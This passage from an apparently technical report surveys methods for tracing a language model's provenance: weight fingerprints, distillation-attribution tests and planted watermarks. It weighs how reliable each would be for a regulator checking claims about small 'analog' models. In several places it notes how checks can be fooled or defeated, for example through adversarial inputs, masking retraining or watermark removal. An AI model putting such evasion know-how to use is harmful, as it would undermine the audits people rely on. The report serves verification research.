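C cancels out, and P only reorders rows and columns, so the singular values don't change. SELF takes the 256 largest singular values from each of the first eight layers, along with a similar set of eigenvalues, and sums the absolute differences between the two models' lists. It counts the models as related if the total is below 24.

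The distances between known relatives suggest how robust the method is. Quantised copies of Llama 2 7B were 0.02 from the original, its chat version was 0.8 away, and CodeLlama, trained on 500 billion more tokens, was 12.7 away. The nearest of ten unrelated models was 34.5 away. Pruning brought a related model closer to the limit of 24. Sheared-Llama 1.3B, which keeps less than a fifth of Llama 2 7B's parameters, was 23.3 away immediately after pruning and 16.8 away after further training. The much deeper cuts proposed for analogs might well produce distances above 24, and a true claim would then fail.

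In SELF, Zhang and colleagues tried to retrain Llama 2 so that its fingerprint would resemble that of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, as a developer who wants a match might do. The retraining ruined the model's language ability, but its fingerprint stayed at a distance of about 53 from Qwen2.5's and only 6 from the original Llama 2's. This is encouraging, though they started from a finished model and did not try to build in the resemblance from the start of training. The fingerprint also covers only two kinds of matrix in eight layers, so a match provides little evidence about where the other weights came from.

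*modelDNA* combines singular values with three simpler statistics, including the direct similarity of sampled weights. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of the full 15 gigabytes, and compares the result with a database of 37 public base models. In a test on documented models, it identified the correct parent for all 13 descendants and raised no false alarms on 107 hard negatives, which were mostly descendants paired with the wrong parent. It found no match for SOLAR, though, because it does not yet align models with different numbers of layers. A regulator could use such a tool to screen a released model for undeclared parents, but a result of "no match" would not prove that the model is original.

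### Where the thresholds come from

| Method | Basis of the threshold | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled copies | Chosen p-value, exact under the two assumptions | False-positive rate equals the threshold |
| Activation matching | Chosen p-value, checked only by experiment | Separated 69 related from 141 unrelated pairs |
| Embedding alignment | Theoretical bound on the p-value | No errors on the LeaFBench collection |
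| SELF's attention spectra | Distance of 24, tuned on known models | 99.6% accuracy on LeaFBench |
| Four combined statistics | Estimated probability of 0.90, undecided from 0.50 to 0.90 | 0 false positives in 107 comparisons |

Zhang and Goldstein's embedding alignment method finds the rotation that best maps one model's embeddings onto the other's, then measures how close that rotation is to a plain reordering of the dimensions. If the overlap between the rotation and the reordering is c and the embeddings have n dimensions, the p-value is at most about n!·exp(−c²/2), where the factorial accounts for every possible reordering.

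They tested this on a model whose embeddings they had erased and retrained with a different token vocabulary, keeping its other weights. With n at 896, an overlap of 94.5 after 1.6 billion tokens was not significant, because the factorial term outweighed the exponential term. By 12 billion tokens the overlap had reached 325.9, and the p-value was about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. The reliability of these p-values depends on the null hypothesis that unrelated models give a uniformly random rotation. The proof of this covers freshly initialised weights, and extending it to trained weights relies on the approximation for AdamW.

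The advantage of a theoretical threshold is that nobody can adjust it after seeing the results. Zhang and Goldstein could have set theirs anywhere from 0.001 to 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵ without changing any verdict on LeaFBench, a public collection of models with known parents. SELF's designers chose a threshold of 24 partly because it gave the best accuracy on LeaFBench, the same collection on which they report 99.6%. Accuracy stayed above 99% for any threshold from 22 to 26, so the exact choice mattered little, but the 99.6% figure is still somewhat optimistic. modelDNA's probabilities come from a formula fitted to synthetic models, and its developers trust its rankings more than the exact values.

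A threshold that works on one set of models and inputs can fail badly on another. REEF, an earlier method, compares two models' activations on the same text and treats similarity below 0.5 as a sign that the models are unrelated. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of measure to seven unrelated models in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*. After they corrected a statistical bias, every pair still scored between 0.61 and 0.80. The average was 0.69, against 0.46 for randomly initialised versions of the same models, so training had made unrelated models more alike.

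Similarity scores also depend on the choice of text. In SELF's experiments, REEF's scores for Llama 2 against unrelated models were around 0.2 on one set of questions and between 0.59 and 0.68 on a set of film reviews. Zhang and colleagues also showed that specially chosen inputs could raise another method's similarity score for two unrelated models from 28% to 95% without changing either model. Commitments lodged in advance limit this, as long as the regulator chooses the inputs.

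### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei had built its 72-billion-parameter Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B by "upcycling", which turns an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model by reusing its weights. The paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), calculates the standard deviation of the weights in each attention matrix, layer by layer. This gives a curve across the layers for each type of matrix, and the test measures how strongly two models' curves correlate.

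Pangu and Qwen2.5 14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Their feed-forward weights were similarly alike, and a model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from one of its own models also kept its parent's curves. TMTPost's *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying* (2025) reports that the accusers also pointed to a copyright notice naming the Qwen team in Huawei's published code.

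Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day, denying that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model, as The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports. It said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab acknowledged that some basic code components drew on open-source work and said it had marked the copyright as the licences require. That would account for the copyright notice without any copying of weights. Chinese developers objected online that standard deviations are too crude to establish descent. The GitHub repository was taken down, and Alibaba had not commented when TMTPost published its report.

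Later research partly supports each side. In Zhang and Goldstein's comparison of methods on LeaFBench, the standard-deviation statistic reached 99.6% accuracy, so it clearly carries information about ancestry. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested the statistic on the harder task of distinguishing fully independent models from models of different sizes in the same series, such as Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. The two groups overlapped considerably, even around a correlation of 0.92. A shared design and training recipe can evidently produce high scores by itself.

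Chen and colleagues propose a spectral measure that separates the groups better. For each matrix, they take the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. If the weights average close to zero, this is the standard deviation multiplied by a constant, so for any one type of matrix their measure is nearly the same as the Pangu paper's. The improvement may come from including the feed-forward matrices in the average.

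The statistic's main weakness is that it reduces a matrix with millions of entries to one number per layer. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, so a curve contains fewer independent points than it seems to. Yoon and colleagues set no cut-off before looking at the result. Their result of 0.927 is suggestive but does not identify a single inherited unit. Pairing individual units would give evidence that is harder to dispute, and anyone could attempt it because both companies have published their weights. Zhang and Goldstein include Pangu in their wider comparison but describe its origin only as "unclear".

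If an analog developer offered a figure like 0.927 in its own favour, the critics' objection would apply just as strongly. A laboratory that trained both models with the same recipe might reach a high correlation without passing on any weights. Such a score could support the claim that the two models share an architecture family and a training method, but it would not show that one came from the other.

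### When the claim is true and the weights do not match

None of these methods can detect distillation into fresh weights, because the student learns to imitate the teacher's outputs while its hidden units keep the arrangement set by its own random initialization. Zhu and colleagues count such a student as independent of its teacher, and according to modelDNA's documentation, no weight-based method can detect distillation. An honest laboratory that followed the analog proposal's budget should therefore expect an unremarkable p-value, such as 0.4. That result would count against a claim of pruning if the test had enough power at that size, but it would not count against a claim of distillation.

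If the student started from an existing small model, the comparison identifies that model, not the teacher. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several smaller ones, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. SELF measures a distance of 3.4 between this model and its starting checkpoint, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that their method works on distilled models, but they did not compare the student with its teacher. The result confirms the student's starting weights but does not test DeepSeek's part in its training. For an analog made this way, a regulator could use the same comparison to check the declared baseline checkpoint.

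Inherited weights prove ancestry but not the rest of the developer's account. A p-value of 10⁻⁶⁹¹⁸ makes it certain that a link exists, but doesn't measure how much of the model the link covers. Zhu and colleagues found that StripedHyena probably shares its embeddings and some of its attention matrices with Mistral 7B, although the two models have different architectures. A developer could carry over one component of its source model, train the rest differently, and still obtain a match for that component. This is a reason to test every layer and report how many match.

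A match also does not establish which model descends from which. Zhang and Goldstein say that their method cannot yet determine which of several related models is closest to another, or what their common ancestor looked like. The source model and the analog might, for example, both descend from an older internal model. Dated commitments to each checkpoint would help to distinguish these possibilities. They would not show which data or teacher the laboratory used after copying the weights, since two models pruned from the same parent and then trained differently can both match it.

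## Looking for the larger model's influence in outputs

A student distilled into fresh weights keeps none of its teacher's weights, so an inspector has to look for the teacher's influence in the text the student writes or the probabilities it assigns to text. These tests need less access than a comparison of weights, since most use only the source model's replies, which a laboratory can supply without revealing the weights. But the evidence is weaker, and a developer can more easily produce a match on purpose. Retraining failed to give one model another's weight fingerprint in the SELF experiments, whereas fine-tuning is designed to change what a model writes.

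### Agreement on the next word

The simplest test suits models that inherit weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare how often two models continue a sentence with the same token:

1. Collect up to a few thousand unfinished sentences of 5 to 20 words whose next word is hard to guess, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile".
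2. Record the token that each model considers most likely to come next.
3. Calculate how often the suspected child agrees with the suspected parent.
4. Calculate how often the child agrees with each of a set of control models, which are similar in kind to the parent but are not ancestors of the child.
5. Report descent only if the child agrees with the parent significantly more often than with every control.

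Suppose that on 1,000 sentences the child agrees with the parent 55% of the time and with the closest control 48% of the time. A standard z-test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.0009. To account for the number of controls, Nikolić and colleagues apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With ten controls and an overall limit of 0.05, the smallest of the ten p-values must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to the largest, which must be at most 0.05. If any p-value exceeds its limit, the test result is "no descent".

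Nikolić and colleagues tested this on over 600 models from Hugging Face, ranging from 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 sentences, 90–95% of the parents the test named were correct (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the true descendants (its recall). Using only 500 sentences raised precision to 95–100% but cut recall to 56% in one of their two collections. A larger sample detects smaller differences in agreement, including some unrelated to descent. The choice of controls mattered even more. With four controls drawn at random from the more varied collection, precision fell below 10%, because a general-purpose model is a poor guide to how often two programming models, for example, agree by chance.

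The method assumes that a derived model keeps most of its parent's predictions. This is reasonable for fine-tuning, which changes the weights so little. In 93% and 89% of cases in the two collections, the true parent agreed with the child more than any other model did. The assumption is much less reliable for an analog model, which would be far smaller than its source model and might inherit none of its weights. Nikolić and colleagues define derivation as fine-tuning and similarly light changes, and they warn that heavier modification can hide a true link.

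The test could also find a false link between two models from the same laboratory. The medium and large versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 agreed on 64% of sentences, compared with an average of 33% for pairs of pre-trained models in that collection, although neither descends from the other. An analog trained on the same data as its claimed source might agree with it just as often without having seen its output. Precision was close to 100% when the tester had a single suspected parent, as a regulator checking an analog would, but the wrong parents in that experiment were chosen at random, whereas a developer making a false claim would name a model that resembled its own.

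For an analog, a more informative question would be whether distillation has brought the small model closer to the source model.

### Likelihood before and after distillation

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, measure this change. They collect replies from each candidate teacher and calculate

$$f=\ell_R(x,y)-\ell_S(x,y)$$

Here y is the teacher's reply to prompt x, R is the baseline checkpoint and S is the student. ℓ is a model's loss on the reply, the average negative log probability it gives the reply's tokens. Suppose the loss falls from 1.3 in the baseline to 0.9 in the student on one teacher's replies, and from 1.2 to 1.1 on another's. The scores are 0.4 and 0.1, so the method selects the first teacher. The inspector needs token probabilities from the student and its baseline, but only text from the teachers.

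When a teacher samples a reply from its own probabilities, another model's expected loss on that reply is the teacher's own unpredictability plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher and the model. The unpredictability is the same for the student and the baseline, so it cancels out of the score, leaving the amount by which training has reduced the divergence from the teacher. That divergence is also the soft term of the distillation loss. Any training that makes the student imitate the teacher's text will therefore raise the score, whether the developer did it to build a good model or to pass the test.

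Rawat and colleagues also tried the method without the baseline, ranking teachers by the probability the student assigned to their text. This ranking favours text that is easy for any model to predict, and it never picked the right teacher for students of Qwen 3 8B or GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's open models.

The researchers made 24 student models by fine-tuning each of four small models on about 1,000 replies from one of three teachers to one of two sets of prompts. They tested their method on the 19 students whose mathematics scores had improved. The method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19, using prompts that the students had not trained on. It also did so when the test prompts were about programming and the training prompts about mathematics. The researchers then tested seven published models: six that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model, and s1.1-32B,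 which another group had trained on R1's output. The method identified R1 from ten candidates for all seven, even though the training prompts for DeepSeek's models are unknown.

This success depended on seeing R1's reasoning. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and on one prompt set its replies averaged about 5,100 words, with fewer than 300 in the final answer. When the researchers scored only the final answers, the method did not pick R1 for any of the seven. Some companies hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary, so outsiders could not reliably run this test on those models. A regulator would need the full reasoning text and would ideally generate it by running the lodged weights itself, since a laboratory that supplied the text could choose examples that suited its analog.

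The instructions given to the teacher also affect how accurately it can be identified. In one experiment, the teacher wrote the training data in a detailed, prescribed format, but researchers tested the students with ordinary prompts. Accuracy fell to 50%, then recovered to 75% when they showed each candidate teacher some of the student's replies as examples. An honest laboratory could avoid this problem by putting its distillation prompts on file.

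### Deciding whether there was a teacher at all

Choosing the most likely teacher from a list assumes that the real teacher is on it. Shi and colleagues, working on image models, preferred this multiple-choice format partly because it needs no absolute threshold. But the format always ranks some candidate first, even if the developer trained on a model that isn't on the list. A regulator has to be able to conclude that none of the candidates fits.

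Rawat and colleagues therefore look at the margin between the two highest average scores, which should be large if the real teacher is on the list. They tested this rule on the 19 students with two prompt sets, with the real teacher either on the list or removed, which makes 76 decisions. The best threshold, a margin of 0.067, was right in 85.5% of them. The same threshold was right in only 53.6% of 28 decisions on the seven published models. That is only slightly better than chance, since the real teacher had been removed in half of those decisions.

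The right threshold depends mainly on the teacher. When the researchers set a new threshold for each published model using the other six, all students of R1, 26 of the 28 decisions were correct. Their full procedure is stricter. It requires the margin to be significantly above the threshold on both prompt sets and the same teacher to rank first on both. With students of the same teacher in the calibration data, it detected 13 of the 19 students and made no false detections. Without them, it still detected 13, but when the researchers removed the right teacher from the list, it named a wrong one for 5 of the 19. All six students it missed were among the seven taught by Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out long reasoning and leaves a much fainter signal.

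Nobody will have calibrated the test with a newly deployed frontier model as the teacher. If a regulator used a threshold set on older models, it could pass a laboratory that had trained its analog on something other than the new model's output, or fail an honest laboratory whose source model leaves a faint signal. To set a sound threshold, the regulator would have to train some student models on the new model's output and others on the output of different models.

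### Grammatical habits

The likelihood method also needs the right baseline checkpoint, which may exist only in the developer's archive. SCOUT, the method in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), needs only text from the student and the candidate teachers. It replaces each word with a tag for its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five tags. Qwen 3 8B often writes phrases such as "let me start", which become verb, pronoun, verb. Llama 3.3 70B tends to put a numbered heading above each step. SCOUT averages these counts into a profile for each teacher, then discards the 15% of patterns that vary least between teachers.

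The next step is to measure the distance δ between each of the student's replies and each teacher's profile. A low distance could just mean that a teacher writes in an ordinary style that resembles everyone's, so SCOUT adjusts for this:

$$Z(S,T)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\delta_i(S,T)-\mu_i(T)}{\sigma(T)}$$

Here μ is the average distance from teacher T's profile to the other candidates' replies to the same prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of those distances. A score of −1 means the student is one standard deviation closer to T than the other candidates are on average. SCOUT picks the teacher with the lowest score, but can return no answer if the second-lowest score is too close to the lowest.

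Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve public models that other developers had built by further training two of DeepSeek's R1 students. Ten of the twelve had gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without any more text from R1. SCOUT picked R1 for all twelve on each of four prompt sets, two of mathematics and two of conversation. The likelihood method also found all twelve on the mathematics prompts when its baseline was the model from before distillation. With the already distilled model as the baseline, it found only 3 of the 12, because the comparison then measured only the training that came after distillation. On the two conversation sets, it found only 0 and 4 of the 12, even with the baseline from before distillation.

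Jang and colleagues also compared the two methods on 19 students trained on mathematics and 19 trained on conversation, all immediately after distillation. A false detection here means that a method selected another teacher when the real one was missing from the list.

| | Likelihood method | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: teacher detected | 11 of 19 | 18 of 19 |
| False detections, teacher seen in calibration | 3 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
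| False detections, teacher not seen | 10 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Conversation: teacher detected | 13 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| False detections, teacher seen in calibration | 5 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| False detections, teacher not seen | 12 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

The likelihood method did worse here than in Rawat and colleagues' own tests, even though the mathematics experiment copied their design, so its error rates seem sensitive to small details. SCOUT did better, with no false detections in 19 trials, but that result is still compatible with a true false-detection rate of up to about 15%.

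A regulator checking an analog should be able to get the baseline from the developer, but the developer then controls part of the measurement. A checkpoint from the wrong stage can hide a real link, and one that predicts the source model's text unusually badly would inflate the score. Comparing the baseline's weights with the analog's would confirm that the analog came from the baseline, and a commitment lodged before distillation would stop the developer from choosing a convenient checkpoint later. SCOUT avoids this problem, but it measures only style. Jang and colleagues leave deliberate attempts to defeat the method for future work, and they have in mind developers who want to avoid a match. A developer who wanted a match could probably pass on grammatical habits easily.

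### Comparison with models trained without the teacher

The methods so far rank several teachers, but a regulator usually has one claimed teacher and wants a p-value for it. In *Poster*, a preliminary study, Chen and Du (2026) calculate one by training "shadow models". They assume that the teacher's owner has logs of the queries that the suspect's developer sent. The auditor uses these queries to train two groups of shadow models from the same starting point, one to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and the other to reproduce reference answers that the teacher did not write.

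For each query, the auditor measures how well every model predicts the teacher's reasoning. The auditor then computes a log-likelihood ratio that measures whether the suspect's result looks more like those of models trained with the teacher or those of models trained without it, and adds up the ratios for all the queries. The p-value comes from the same ranking formula as in the test with shuffled weights, except that models trained without the teacher replace the shuffled copies. With 50 such models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02.

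Chen and Du used Qwen2.5 7B as the teacher, Llama 3.2 3B as the starting point and 500 queries. On a single query, a distilled model scored higher than an independent one only 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding up the scores from all 500 queries separated the two groups completely, and the test detected every distilled suspect at the 0.02 level without flagging any independent one. It also detected students trained on a paraphrase of the teacher's reasoning, at the 0.05 level. This matters for analogs because a laboratory might reword its reasoning text to protect it before using it.

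Two of the study's assumptions are hard to meet in a theft case. The audit queries must come from the suspect's training data, and the auditor must train the shadow models the same way the suspect was trained. The developer of an analog has the data and the recipe and can hand them over. But the regulator should draw its own sample from the full distillation dataset, because a list the developer picked might contain the few queries the analog had learned.

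Upadhyay and colleagues budget 1,000 GPU-hours to distill an analog. Repeating that step for 100 shadow models would take 100,000 GPU-hours and cost about $1.2 million at the price implied by their budget, thirteen times as much as the analog itself. Shorter runs would be cheaper but would no longer match the procedure being tested.

Chen and Du's independent models all learned from reference answers, not from another model's reasoning. A small p-value therefore makes it unlikely that the suspect learned only from such answers, but it doesn't rule out a different reasoning model as the teacher. An analogous test's comparison group should include students of the laboratory's other models and of the leading public ones.

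### Contact with the teacher's text, and how much of it

Researchers designed these tests for theft cases, where any use of the teacher's output may break the rules, so a test that picks up slight traces is useful. But a claim that a small model is a distilled analog implies that the teacher's output did much to shape it.

Rawat and colleagues measured how soon the signal appears. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a teacher's replies in batches of 16 and ran their test after every batch. After 32 replies, the test identified all three teachers correctly. A single small update was enough, since the first batch had left the model unchanged because the learning rate started near zero. A positive result therefore shows that the small model was trained on the source model's text, but it cannot distinguish a few dozen examples from the 1,000 GPU-hours of distillation in the analog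 budget.

The size of the score is also an unreliable guide to the amount of training, because it varies much more between teachers than between students of the same teacher. A regulator could build its own scale by training copies of the baseline on 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 replies from the source model and seeing where the analog falls, but it would have to repeat this for each source model. The scale would also measure only how closely the analog imitates the source's text, which is more a matter of fidelity than of provenance.

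Recent training can also mask earlier training. Jang and colleagues took 18 students, each trained on one teacher, and trained them again on 800 replies from a different teacher, giving 36 combinations. SCOUT identified the second teacher in 16 of the 36 after 40 replies (5% of the new training) and in all 36 after 200 (25%). A follow-up with 1,000 new replies tested whether SCOUT could still detect the first teacher once the researchers had removed the second from the list. By the end, it did so in 6 of 18 cases, the same as guessing. The likelihood method was somewhat slower to switch but identified the second teacher in 14 of the 18 cases by the end.

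A small model can therefore match the source model even if most of its abilities came from elsewhere and the source model contributed only the last stage. The same effect could hurt an honest laboratory that distilled first and then did safety training on text from another model. Reinforcement learning seems to do less damage, judging by the twelve descendants of R1. If the laboratory lodged a checkpoint from immediately after distillation, the inspector could test the model at that stage. Records of the training run would show how much text the laboratory used from each teacher and in what order, which outputs alone cannot show.

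One method, from *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), bears on the extent of a teacher's influence. It compares the probabilities that the teacher, the original student and the distilled student give to each sentence the distilled student writes. It attributes a sentence to the teacher if the teacher gives it a much higher probability than the original student does, and to the original student in the opposite case. If those two roughly agree but the distilled student's probability differs (usually because it is higher), the method treats the sentence as something both could already do that distillation has "boosted". If all three probabilities are close, it treats the sentence as shared.

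They applied this to two models that DeepSeek distilled from versions of R1 and to a third model, LIMO-v2, which had several teachers. On difficult mathematics and science questions, sentences from the teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average. The teacher's own sentences were most common near the start of a reply, where the model analyses the question and plans its answer. This suggests that much of distillation's effect is to bring out patterns the student already had.

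An inspector could calculate the same shares for an analog if the source model, the baseline checkpoint and the analog were all on a trusted machine. A very low share of teacher sentences would fit poorly with a claim of heavy distillation. A high share would be harder to interpret, because the method compares only the models it is given. If the training text came from another teacher that writes similarly, the source model would probably assign high probability to many of the same sentences, and the method would attribute them to the source model.

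### Siblings, and teachers that learned from one another

A source model is most easily confused with its relatives. Jang and colleagues tested this with seven models trained on R1's output. When testing each model, they added the other six to the list of candidate teachers. SCOUT had picked R1 for all seven from the original ten candidates, but picked it for only one from the longer list. Every other method that used outputs alone also picked R1 for only one. The likelihood method, with the correct baseline, still picked R1 for six of the seven.

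Laboratories have many such related models of their own, including earlier versions, mid-sized models and unreleased checkpoints. A laboratory might distil its analog from a cheaper mid-sized model that had itself learned from the flagship, then name the flagship as the source. If the regulator's list contained only the flagship and a handful of other companies' models, the flagship could easily be the best match. The list therefore has to include the laboratory's own related models, but outsiders may not know that some of them exist. A test based only on style would probably fail to distinguish between these models, so the baseline checkpoint becomes much more important.

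Teachers from different companies may be related too. Rawat and colleagues applied their method to Alibaba's QwQ-32B, using the November 2024 preview version as the baseline. R1 ranked first among the candidate teachers by a wide margin. It came out in January 2025, two months before the final QwQ-32B, so Alibaba could have trained on its output. When the researchers tested R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. These results, which the researchers call preliminary, show how hard it is to find candidate teachers that have not influenced one another.

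OpenAI's GPT-OSS models are the closest analog in these experiments, because OpenAI has private reasoning models and published these for anyone to download. The test did not work well on them. Rawat and colleagues had no suitable baseline, so they used GPT-2 XL, a much older OpenAI model. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest, while o1 ranked low. The researchers suggest that R1 and QwQ may themselves have learned from o1, which would explain the ranking without OpenAI having trained its open models on Chinese competitors' output. OpenAI also doesn't release o1's full reasoning, which lowers o1's score.

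A second test pointed towards o1. It relies on o1 and o3's unusually frequent use of special characters, such as bullets and mathematical symbols. Rawat and colleagues scored o1's replies twice, once as written and once with plain codes replacing these characters, and measured how much the codes raised the loss relative to the baseline. The gap was 0.06 to 0.07 for four students they had trained on o1's output, and at most 0.04 for models with no known link to it. For GPT-OSS-120B it was between 0.32 and 0.83, depending on the baseline. But R1's gap was even larger, so the characters may have reached GPT-OSS by more than one route. Rawat and colleagues call their conclusion about GPT-OSS highly uncertain.

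There is also a mathematical limit on what outputs can reveal. Suppose an inspector has to decide between two possible training histories that are equally likely beforehand. Jang and colleagues prove that the inspector's accuracy cannot exceed

$$\frac{1+\mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the outputs that the two histories would produce, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is 0.2, no test that uses only those outputs can be right more than 60% of the time. A better method can't overcome this, but different evidence can, such as a baseline checkpoint, training records or a watermark in the teacher's text.

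The tests are more convincing when an inspector uses them to look for a teacher that the developer did not declare. A laboratory that says it distilled its own flagship has no reason to want a strong match with a competitor's model, so such a match would need an explanation. That explanation might be innocent. For instance, the flagship might have been trained on text that the competitor's model wrote and other people posted online. Finding no match would not clear the laboratory, because later training on a few hundred examples from its own model can be enough to hide an earlier teacher.

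## Watermarks and planted fingerprints

The tests described so far look for traces that training leaves by accident. A planted mark is a secret signal that someone deliberately adds to the source model or its text, so that an inspector who knows the secret can later look for it in the released model. There is no reason to expect an arbitrary signal in other teachers, or even in the source model's close relatives. A match can therefore be far more specific than a resemblance in style, although what it proves depends on who held the secret.

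### A bit string in the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, hid a string of bits in one layer of an image classifier. The owner draws a secret matrix X of random numbers, with one row for each bit. To read a bit, the owner multiplies the layer's weights (averaged over its filters) by the numbers in that row and adds up the results. A negative total means 0, and anything else means 1. To write the bits, the owner adds a second term to the training loss:

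$$E(w)=E_0(w)-\lambda\sum_j\big[b_j\log y_j+(1-b_j)\log(1-y_j)\big],\qquad y_j=\sigma\Big(\sum_i X_{ji}w_i\Big)$$

Here E₀ is the ordinary loss, b is the desired bit, σ maps the total to a value y between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the mark. Suppose the layer has three weights, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, and the row is 1, 2, −1. The total is −0.4, which reads as 0. If the owner wants a 1, then y is 0.40 and the penalty is 0.91 before scaling by λ. Training adjusts the weights until the total turns positive. A classifier with a 256-bit mark had a test error of 7.97%, compared with 8.04% without one, and the whole mark remained after the researchers pruned 65% of the parameters.

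A model made without knowledge of the matrix would match all 256 bits with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. That figure assumes the owner fixed the matrix before seeing the model. Someone who chooses the matrix afterward can find one that extracts any desired string, so the owner needs a dated commitment to the matrix.

For an analog, this kind of mark adds little to a comparison of natural weights. If each of several related checkpoints had its own bit string, the mark could help identify which one the laboratory pruned. But rotating and shrinking the layers, as Mistral did, changes the numbers the matrix is applied to and would probably destroy the mark.

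### Secret prompts with fixed replies

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, trained image classifiers to give randomly chosen labels, such as "automobile", to 100 abstract pictures. The marked models gave all 100 pictures their assigned labels. An unmarked model matched 7% of the assigned labels when there were ten possible labels and 1% when there were a hundred. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed.

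Here too, the owner has to commit to the pictures and labels before any check. Each check also reveals the pictures it uses, and anyone who sees them can retrain a model on them. Adi and colleagues therefore rely on an honest judge, or on several sets of pictures that the owner reveals one at a time.

Versions for language models use secret text prompts. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, describe one version with eight prompts, another with ten and a third with 1,024. The prompts can look odd enough for a thief to filter them out. Xu, Han and Xing (2025), in *EverTracer*, measured perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. One method's prompts scored 1,048, while two sets of ordinary prompts scored 48 and 166.

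EverTracer avoids strange prompts by making a model memorise 100 ordinary news texts. The tester checks whether the model gives the exact wording a higher probability than slightly altered versions, and compares the result with a reference model trained on similar texts. With false positives held to 5%, EverTracer recognised 97% to 100% of the memorised texts in unmodified marked models. But much of this work is about stealth, which matters little to a regulator who can download the released model and run it without the developer's filters. The regulator needs a mark that carries over to a student model trained on the marked model's outputs.

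### A bias in the choice of words

The third kind of mark affects everything a model writes. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) use the preceding token to seed a random number generator, which picks a "green list" containing a fraction γ of the vocabulary. They add a constant δ to the score of every green token before the model chooses the next token. A secret key can be part of the seed, so only its holder can reconstruct the lists. The bias has a large effect where several words would do, but little where one word is nearly certain, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

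The tester needs only the text and the key. If G of the T tokens are green, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Suppose γ is 0.25 and the text has 200 tokens. Unmarked text would contain about 50 green tokens. If the tester counts 80, z is 30/6.1, or 4.9, a score that about one in two million unmarked texts would reach by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4 as an example, which gives a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000. The tester should count a repeated phrase only once, because its tokens have the same colour every time.

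Companies now use text watermarks in their products. According to *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026), Anthropic announced that its models released after 2 August 2026 carry a version of SynthID-Text, which uses a keyed tournament to choose between candidate words. Anthropic has not disclosed the settings. Desyatirikov ran ten versions of a published test on Claude Fable 5.1 without the key and did not detect the mark.

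A redesigned test found a shift in Fable's word choices that two presumably unmarked Claude models did not show. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across the test conditions, so the result was "inconclusive" under a rule set in advance. An unmarked open model also showed a shift of similar size in a control experiment. After Anthropic listed the two other Claude models as marked, one of them developed the same pattern, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation. Investigating this took an outsider thousands of queries, while someone with the key should be able to settle it far more easily.

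### Which marks reach the student

Distillation can transfer only what appears in the teacher's outputs on the training prompts. A bit string embedded in the weights is designed not to affect those outputs, so a student trained from fresh weights does not inherit it. A planted response to a secret prompt is also lost unless that prompt appears in the distillation data.

Sun and colleagues tested this with PROSE, a fingerprint that affects how a model phrases its conclusions on one subject, in this case school mathematics. They trained the teacher to build its final sentences on private templates, such as a particular way of relating a calculation to its result. The tester asks 100 new questions and counts the conclusions that fit a template. They estimated that an unmarked model would match on at most 2.95% of replies. To keep the chance of a false pass below one in a thousand, they required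 more than 22 matches.

They then trained students on 1,000 replies from a marked 3-billion-parameter teacher. The student failed the test when none of the replies involved mathematics. When 5% of them (50 replies) did, it produced 57 matching conclusions and passed, and larger shares led to about 90. Five other planted fingerprints, including those based on secret prompts, failed at every share of mathematics.

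One of those five was a green-list watermark that applied only to mathematics. It failed, whereas *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, by Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), found that marked training text can leave a detectable trace in a model, which they call "radioactivity". The results may differ because Sander and colleagues used a more sensitive test and fine-tuned on 100,000 question-and-answer pairs, a hundred times as many as Sun and colleagues' students saw. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) also found that students can learn a teacher's watermark, but that they need far more examples when the mark distorts the text only slightly.

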